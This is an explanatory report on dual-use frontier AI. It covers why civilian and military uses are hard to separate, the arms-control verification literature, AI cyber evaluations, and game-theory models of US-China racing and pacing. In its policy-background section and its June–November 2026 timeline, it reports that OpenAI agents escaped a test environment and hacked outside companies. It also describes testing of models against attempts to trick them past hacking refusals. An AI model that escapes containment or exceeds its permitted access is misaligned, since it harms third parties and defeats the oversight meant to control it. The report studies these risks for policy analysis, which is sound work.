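# Dual-use AI and the competition between the United States, China and the European Union over the pace of development

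## What dual use and pacing mean, and who the three powers are

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) serves both civilian purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. The most capable models of 2026 use the same abilities to write software, assist scientists, search computer systems for security flaws and sift intelligence for armed forces. The United States, China and the European Union compete for the wealth and power they expect from such models, and all three face the accidents and attacks that the models make possible. During 2026, leading AI companies, the European Commission and others called for deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work could keep up, but the US and Chinese governments refused. The central question is whether rivals can slow down together when the same technology strengthens both their economies and their armies.

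### Dual use

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military (or harmful) purposes. The term dates from the nuclear debates of the early Cold War. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, calls the term "somewhat ill-defined" and treats dual-use AI as a spectrum. At the civilian end are commercial cloud services that also host military systems. Further along are commercial large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can converse, reason and write code. Armed forces adapt them for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Bego finds some civilian value even at the military end, where software that guides a drone to its target could help an oil company monitor remote installations.

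A general-purpose model is an extreme case of dual use because nobody fixes its uses in advance. A uranium centrifuge, by contrast, does one job, and inspectors can measure how far the enrichment has gone. A model that can reason about computer code can find flaws for engineers to repair or for intruders to exploit, so a developer who trained that skill away would weaken defenders as well as attackers. The security researcher Dawn Song argues in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, already discover and exploit real software vulnerabilities.

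Two properties largely decide how hard a dual-use technology is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military form from its civilian form. Integration is how deeply it is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Frontier AI combines low distinguishability with growing integration. For example, an army and a bank may run identical copies of a model.

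### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Making one requires specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), a primer from a research group that collects data on the industry. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, records that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the majority of the chips in AI data centres. TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits.

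Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Chips differ in strength, so analysts often convert them into equivalents of one type, Nvidia's H100. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months.

Most of this capacity belongs to a few firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers (or "laboratories"), rent almost all of the compute they use. A government that wanted to slow the largest training runs would therefore have only a few companies to deal with.

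In a training run, many thousands of chips work on one computation for weeks or months. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers called parameters. It predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that error less likely. After a very large number of these steps, the developer usually trains the model further on tasks such as programming, with rewards for success. The finished parameters are called the model's weights. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. In the last stage, deployment, the company runs the weights on its servers and gives customers or its own staff access. Running a model also takes compute, so a country's supply of compute limits how many AI agents it can run at once.

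Compute matters so much because of what researchers call scaling laws. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that model performance has risen predictably as developers increased model size, data and computing power, and that many laboratory leaders expect this to continue. Other researchers doubt that it will.

A model's abilities can spread beyond the company that paid to train it in two ways. Some developers publish open weights, the model's numerical parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies once they circulate, and a foreign army can obtain them as easily as a start-up can. The other way is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, even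 though the stronger model's weights never leave their owner's servers.

Automating AI research means having AI systems propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and use the results to build the next model. If that model is a better researcher than the last, it can speed up work on the one after it. Segal notes that rapidly self-improving systems could widen the gap between the leading powers and the followers until the followers can never close it. This prospect gives a leader a reason to hurry, and it is also the main reason many developers want a way to slow down.

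### Pacing, pauses, bans and limits on use

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. One form would be a yearly cap on the growth of training runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that developers may have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The same month, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, distinguishes the request to build these tools from a demand to slow down immediately.

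A pause stops some activity for a time. OpenAI paused its own model training in July after its agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a bad enough result would trigger a pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause in such a case.

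A ban prohibits an activity indefinitely, though it may name conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 a group of researchers and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in all fields. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it.

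A limit on particular uses forbids certain applications without restricting development. Anthropic tried to set such limits on its model Claude and got into a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Segal, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

Dual use makes it hard to choose among these instruments. A limit on uses preserves the commercial gains, but it also leaves the dangerous ability in place, and a rival has little more than a promise that nobody will use it. Pacing, pauses and bans restrict the ability itself, so they hold back medicine and software along with weapons. A state that accepts such restrictions alone may give its competitors both the market and the military advantage. This is why there is interest in coordinated restraint, in which two or more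 rivals accept limits on condition that the others do too. Such a bargain requires verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

### The three powers

How much of the AI industry a country holds depends on whether one looks at where firms have their headquarters or where the work happens. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and treat the two separately. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland have links to nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link proves that the government is in control.

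Four measures give a rough picture of the three powers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs, grouped by where the company running them is based. Stanford HAI totals private investment in AI companies, and Segal gives the number of notable models from each place. The figures for Europe generally cover a wider area than the EU.

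| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | part of the remaining 18% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing hubs, by operator's home | 87 | 39 | 6 | GZERO Media |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion (83% of the world total) | $12.4 billion (4%) | $20.9 billion (6%) | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 | Segal |

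Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI counts chips by owner and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by electricity use and puts the share at about 11%, presumably because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. The United States is far ahead by either measure, and its lead in hardware is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

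Private investment figures understate Chinese funding because they leave out the state. Stanford HAI notes that government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than private investors supplied from 2013 to 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, puts total AI spending in 2026 at $764 billion for the United States and $102 billion for China, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio for private investment alone is 23 to 1.

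The United States has the leading laboratories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and most of the compute, nearly all of which private companies own. America's biggest technology firms will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). The federal government budgeted roughly $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal. The government depends on private companies for frontier AI, and those companies sometimes disagree with it.

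China is the closest behind the United States. Its best models trail the American frontier by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Analysts use "lead" to mean the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. Chinese firms also publish the strongest open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot, for example, releases its Kimi models with open weights.

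Hardware is China's weak point. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China has only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. It is better supplied with researchers and electricity. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented. China added more than eight times as much new generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

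The European Union is a distant third in compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The EU's influence comes from its market of about 450 million people and the law that governs access to it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and places the heaviest duties on the most capable models. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

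Europe's other strength is ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. ASML does not ship these machines to China, although it still sells some less advanced ones there and expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, Heffernan reports. The restriction comes from export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods, software or technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, so the EU institutions in Brussels cannot use the company as leverage on their own.

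### Events of June to November 2026

- June 12: The US government uses export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models, a step that Nolan covers.
- July 21: OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Axios reports.
- July 28: More than 1,200 employees of AI companies publish the statement "Pacing the Frontier", whose text Mowshowitz reproduces.
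- September 3: Lead sponsors of US state laws on frontier AI call on the laboratories to pace development together, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the New York State Assembly.
- Late September: French President Emmanuel Macron invites India, Brazil, Canada and Gulf states to pool computing power in a "third way", according to GZERO Media.
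- November: A Chinese machine, LineShine, tops the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, Heffernan notes.

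## Why civilian and military AI are hard to separate

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some weapons by treaty. Rockets carry both satellites and warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why some technologies escape control. In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and integration, or how widely a technology is used in both the military and the civilian economy. They conclude that AI has the worst combination of the two for reaching an agreement. This conclusion may hold more strongly for some parts of AI than for others.

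### Detection and disclosure

Two states that limit a weapon each need to know that the other is complying. To show compliance, a state has to reveal something about its forces or factories, which its rival could use to plan an attack or copy a product. An agreement works only if each state reveals enough for the other to detect cheating, but not too much else. If no arrangement meets both conditions, the states may keep arming even though each would prefer a mutual limit.

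Distinguishability, or how easily the military version of a technology can be told from the civilian one, determines how much the parties need to see. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by asking how different the military version looks, whether engineers develop it separately, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. Battleships were easy to recognise by their heavy guns and armour, and shipyards built them differently from merchant ships. A laboratory that grows dangerous microbes for vaccine research is much harder to tell from one that grows them for weapons. Satellite photographs are of little use in telling such laboratories apart, so the parties need better spies or inspectors inside the building.

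Integration determines how much those inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by the range of a technology's uses and by its cost, since cheap technologies spread further. In their example of a treaty limiting armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they could study the power systems of commercial products, find weak points in other military drones and estimate how many drones the country could produce in a war. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

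The two properties give four combinations. The table sets each one beside the historical record that Vaynman and Volpe compiled.

| Type of technology | Predicted prospects for agreement | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Modest, with intrusive inspections | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
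| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Modest, with little or no inspection | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated countries) | Warships |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Worst | 5 | 1 (without verification) | Cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so they split those by period, which gave 29 episodes. They drew the list from earlier catalogues of military technology and checked it against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They then scored each technology as high or low on each property and searched the negotiations for signs that detection or disclosure had caused problems. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it.

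However, Vaynman and Volpe both scored the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, and some of their placements are debatable. They count the lack of an agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for their argument, though their summary mentions no attempt to negotiate one. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet they place biotechnology in the worst category and chemical technology in a better one. The chemical case matters because the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention provides for intrusive inspections of an industry that supplies much of the economy. Companies pressed for limits on those inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the treaty went ahead. Wide civilian use may therefore be compatible with inspection, at least where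 the military use is narrow.

### The same rivals, with different results

The most convincing evidence comes from cases where the technology changed but the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

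Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads and kept flying from well-known sites, while the armed forces moved their missiles into underground silos. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the SALT negotiations. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, which certainly helped. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American analysts in 1971 based their judgement on physical differences between the rockets.

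Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify the purpose of most Soviet spacecraft, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could "create an unacceptable risk" by exposing other military and civilian uses of space.

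Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations cannot fully explain these failures, because the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979 and, in 1987, a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, with highly intrusive inspections.

Biological weapons are the only case in the worst category where states reached an agreement. In 1925 they banned the use of germ weapons in battle, which is the easiest activity to observe. From the 1950s, molecular biology spread through medicine and industry, and peaceful and hostile work continued to use much the same equipment. The later Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons themselves but has no verification procedures, which is why Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed.

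### AI layer by layer

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join cyber weapons and satellites in the worst category. They reason that only an AI system's inner workings would reveal its purpose, and that no state will want to show those to a rival if similar software runs in its other weapons and its industry. But the layers of AI, from chips to finished weapons, differ. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written by an OpenAI employee, applies the idea of distinguishability to each stage of making and using a general-purpose model.

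Hickey rates the distinguishability of military and civilian compute as low to medium. The same processors can model the climate or simulate a military campaign. Chips inside weapons are a partial exception, because they need durability and reliability more than speed, and armed forces often use older designs for them. But intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on ordinary chips in an ordinary data centre. In the appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe score both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They left such general technologies out of their dataset because states had never had much to gain from limiting them, and including them would have overstated the support for their theory. Their dataset therefore does not directly test whether states could limit AI chips.

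The appendix describes a close parallel from after the First World War, when the victorious powers sent inspectors into German factories to separate general machinery from machinery made for war. Many machines could serve both purposes, and the firm Rhein-Metall built artillery under the cover of railway work. The inspectors had the authority of a victorious alliance, which no inspector of American or Chinese data centres would have.

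A large training run uses a great deal of electricity and water and gives off heat, so Hickey thinks that satellites and sensors might detect one. These signs would show the run's size but not its purpose. In the first and most expensive stage of training, a model for hospitals and a model for an army can learn from the same general data. The later stage, fine-tuning, reveals more about purpose, because a developer who trains a model on images from reconnaissance satellites probably has a military use in mind. But fine-tuning needs much less data, so a state could train a model openly for civilian purposes and then adapt it for war cheaply and out of sight.

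The weights of a finished model are the hardest layer to classify as civilian or military. Hickey rates algorithms, including weights, as very low in distinguishability, and adds that the files are small enough to move without easy detection. Tests can show what a model can do, but a general model can usually do both civilian and military work. For example, OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the same model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

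States could once signal their intentions through the narrow systems they deployed. Hickey recalls that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done little against Russia's, so its deployment signalled that the Americans were worried about Iran. A government that adopts a general-purpose model cannot send such a signal, because the model has no comparable limits for others to observe.

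**Deployed systems.** Once a model is in service, its users and the software around it give some indication of its purpose, and Hickey rates the distinguishability of civilian and military uses at this layer as medium. Companies already separate some uses at this layer. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company trained the model to refuse prohibited help with hacking and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The distinction depends on who is asking and why, which OpenAI can monitor to some extent but a foreign government cannot.

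**Particular weapons.** Military and civilian uses are easiest to tell apart at the layer of physical weapons. A missile has a recognisable shape, range and launcher, and converting it to another purpose is expensive. Hickey therefore favours limits on weapon platforms over limits on models. But the AI inside a weapon stays hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report by Scharre and Lamberth for the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that a "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one.

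### A commercial model in a targeting system

The American military's Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, helps officers find and select targets. During the 2026 war with Iran, Anthropic's Claude supported American operations, and Maven reportedly ran a commercial AI model. Commercial developers were already moving into military work before the war. In 2025, Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department to develop specialised models for government use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

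Maven illustrates how little outsiders can observe. Engineers make a commercial model part of a targeting system by connecting it to military data and giving officers access to it, and they do this on military networks that a rival cannot inspect. Outsiders can see the air strikes, but not whether an analyst or a model proposed the target. Even after a war, other governments have to rely on press reports and leaks to learn which model an army used and for what.

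The case also makes part of Hickey's analysis out of date. In 2024 Hickey judged the military integration of general-purpose models to be "very limited", since they were not reliable enough for many military settings, and expected the barriers to fall as the models improved. Two years later a commercial model was reportedly part of a wartime targeting system. Greater military integration also makes inspection riskier, because examining such a model could now reveal how an army chooses its targets as well as how a company builds its products. Armed forces can use a general model for planning, supply, intelligence and targeting, whereas chemical weapons remained a speciality of a few military units.

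### Finding flaws in software

Attack and defence overlap most in software security. A model searching a program for flaws reads the code, identifies a likely mistake, and writes an input meant to make the program misbehave. If the program then reveals data it should protect, the flaw is real. An engineer can use this demonstration to write and test a repair, while an intruder can use it to break in. The work is the same up to that point, so an observer who watched every step could not tell which of them was doing it.

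The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this ability in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details, and was told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division.

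AISI spent five months building a simulated network to test AI models' cybersecurity abilities, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

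In 2025 the best models completed about half of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a smaller and weakly defended test network.

The test had important limits. No security team was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should first have had to break into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the results do not prove that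 AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second evaluator, Irregular, reports that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The public version has the same underlying ability, but refusals and monitoring systems restrict its use. The difference between the commercial product and the attack tool is therefore a set of safeguards that OpenAI can remove for a user it trusts, such as a testing institute. When a model's weights are open, users can remove the safeguards themselves. According to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, the National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open models are four to six months behind the frontier,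 so they could have similar abilities during 2027.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Four days after AISI's report, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The new American post-quantum encryption standards are not affected because they rest on different mathematics.

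Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings, and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. They describe the work as defensive, since early discovery gives others time to replace the weak methods. This account is reasonable, but a rival would expect to hear the same one if the work had been offensive. Inspectors cannot look for a mathematical weakness as they would a physical object. Anyone who understands the weakness can use it to protect messages or to read them, and the Chinese and French governments cannot verify what American agencies will do with their advance notice.

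Cryptography is a difficult case for pacing too. The researchers found the weaknesses during pre-release testing of what the models could do, which is safety work that pacing would make time for. To an outsider, such a test could look the same as a codebreaking programme. OpenAI and Anthropic also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one against coordinated restraint, because the adversaries would be slowing down as well.

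### Could states limit particular uses instead?

Scharre and Lamberth do not expect states to ban all military AI, which they compare to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But they point out that states did regulate particular products of industry, including exploding bullets and poison gas, without restricting factories or civilian chemistry. More recently, states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not other lasers. On this view, an agreement only has to name a forbidden weapon that everyone can recognise, without separating civilian AI from military AI in general.

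Scharre and Lamberth find that states have mostly kept to complete bans on a type of weapon, while rules that allowed a weapon against some targets and forbade it against others collapsed in wartime. Their main examples of rules that collapsed are those for submarines and bombers. Most rules for a general-purpose AI model would likewise permit some uses and forbid others. They might let an army use the model to analyse intelligence but not to choose targets, or to find flaws in software but only to repair them. Officers would have to keep to these limits under pressure for the rules to hold.

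Limits on military software are also hard to verify, because a state could reinstall a forbidden program after the inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that outsiders can see and that are hard to change. For example, states worried about swarms of autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they contain AI. States could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other countries' ships. Both proposals seem workable, but the drone ban would be harder to verify than it sounds. Vaynman and Volpe classify military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones only until 2006. After that, cheap commercial models became so widespread that drones moved into the worst category.

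Neither approach would do much to limit Maven or cyber operations. A rule that a human must approve every strike would be valuable, but rivals could not observe whether an army was following it. Even the supplier of a model may have trouble enforcing such conditions, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. For technologies like these, Vaynman and Volpe propose regulating what states do instead of what they possess, but they concede that a victim could respond only after the damage was done. The victim of a cyberattack may also be unable to identify the attacker. Limits on particular uses are therefore most promising for visible weapons such as missiles and uncrewed ships, and weakest for the work that depends most on frontier models.

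It was hard to see whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead, so several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, whatever they carried. A cap on all AI training runs above a certain size would work the same way. The parties would have to find and measure the large runs, but not establish what each model was for. Such a cap would also hold back civilian work, and the parties would still have to reveal something to a rival about their most valuable data centres.

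## When competition makes rivals take more risk

A cap on large training runs lasts only as long as each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out when both sides would prefer to keep it. Its models of technology races describe each country with a few numbers, such as the value of winning and the harm from an accident. They cannot predict what the United States or China will do, but they help identify what would have to change for restraint to become the better choice.

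### Two simple games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. Each cell in the table gives two invented payoffs, the American one first and the Chinese one second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

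The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Its payoffs are the same as in the table above, except that the two highest are swapped.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by matching what its rival does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

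Whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how a country would fare if it raced while its rival held back. It is a prisoner's dilemma if the country would gain more in wealth and military power than it risked by hurrying. It is a stag hunt if hurrying is so dangerous to the country itself that it would rather hold back, provided its rival does too. Both games also require that a country's worst result be holding back while its rival races.

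In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They argue that countries are likely to accelerate development if the advantage of getting AGI first exceeds the perceived downsides of accelerating. If the downsides are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race.

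Others dispute the facts that go into the comparison. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the usual case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race for that advantage would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the systems, which makes it a trust dilemma, in effect a stag hunt.

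Some laboratory leaders also describe a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by persuading the others to stop.

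### How bad a disaster must be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when the danger becomes great enough to change the game between two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1.

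Under the paper's formulas, when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

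A joint pause is harder to arrange when one state is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. The frontrunner would then join a mutual pause if C exceeded 0.4, but the laggard would join only if C exceeded 2.8. All these thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15%. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

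The prospect of a larger disaster does not always deter countries from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the rival is already racing and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A country then faces the same global disaster whether it waits or deploys first, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice. Tan concludes that smaller accidents will not stop the race either, and proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's gains.

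The two models differ on whether one country's restraint makes a disaster less likely. It does in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a state that pauses may still win and would then win safely, but it does not in Tan's. Tan's assumption suits a country deciding whether to stop alone while its rival continues, but is less suited to judging an agreement under which both would slow down.

### Repeated play

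Countries choose between restraint and racing many times, because developers keep training new models, and each country can react to its rival's earlier choices. Let T be the payoff from cheating on a rival that keeps the agreement, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual racing, with T > R > P. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. Suppose both countries show restraint until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both race forever. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheater gets T in each of those rounds and P in every later one.

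Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) before discovery and P·d^k/(1 − d) afterwards. Comparing the two totals shows that restraint holds only if

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side detects cheating after one round, d must be at least 0.5. If detection takes two rounds, d² must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.71. A government with a d of 0.6 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second.

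Dual use makes restraint harder to sustain by changing both sides of the inequality. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, so cheating takes longer to detect, which raises k. A cheater gains customers as well as weapons, which raises T. If T rises from 5 to 7, the right-hand side becomes 0.67, and with a two-round delay d must be at least 0.82 for restraint to hold.

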